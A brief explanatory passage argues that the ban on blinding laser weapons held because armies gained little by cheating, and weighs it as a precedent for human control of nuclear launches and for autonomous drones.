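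Armies had little reason to cheat on the ban on blinding lasers. They already had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, and they could keep the lasers they valued, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs. The ban covers only weapons specifically designed to blind, so an army doesn't break it if a rangefinder accidentally injures someone's eyes. Each army was probably better off if nobody used blinding lasers than if it alone had them, so there was no prisoner's dilemma.

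The ban on blinding laser weapons is a good precedent for promises such as keeping people in control of nuclear launches, where neither government gains much by cheating. It is a weaker precedent for autonomous drones, because an army facing heavy jamming has no other cheap weapon that does the same job.
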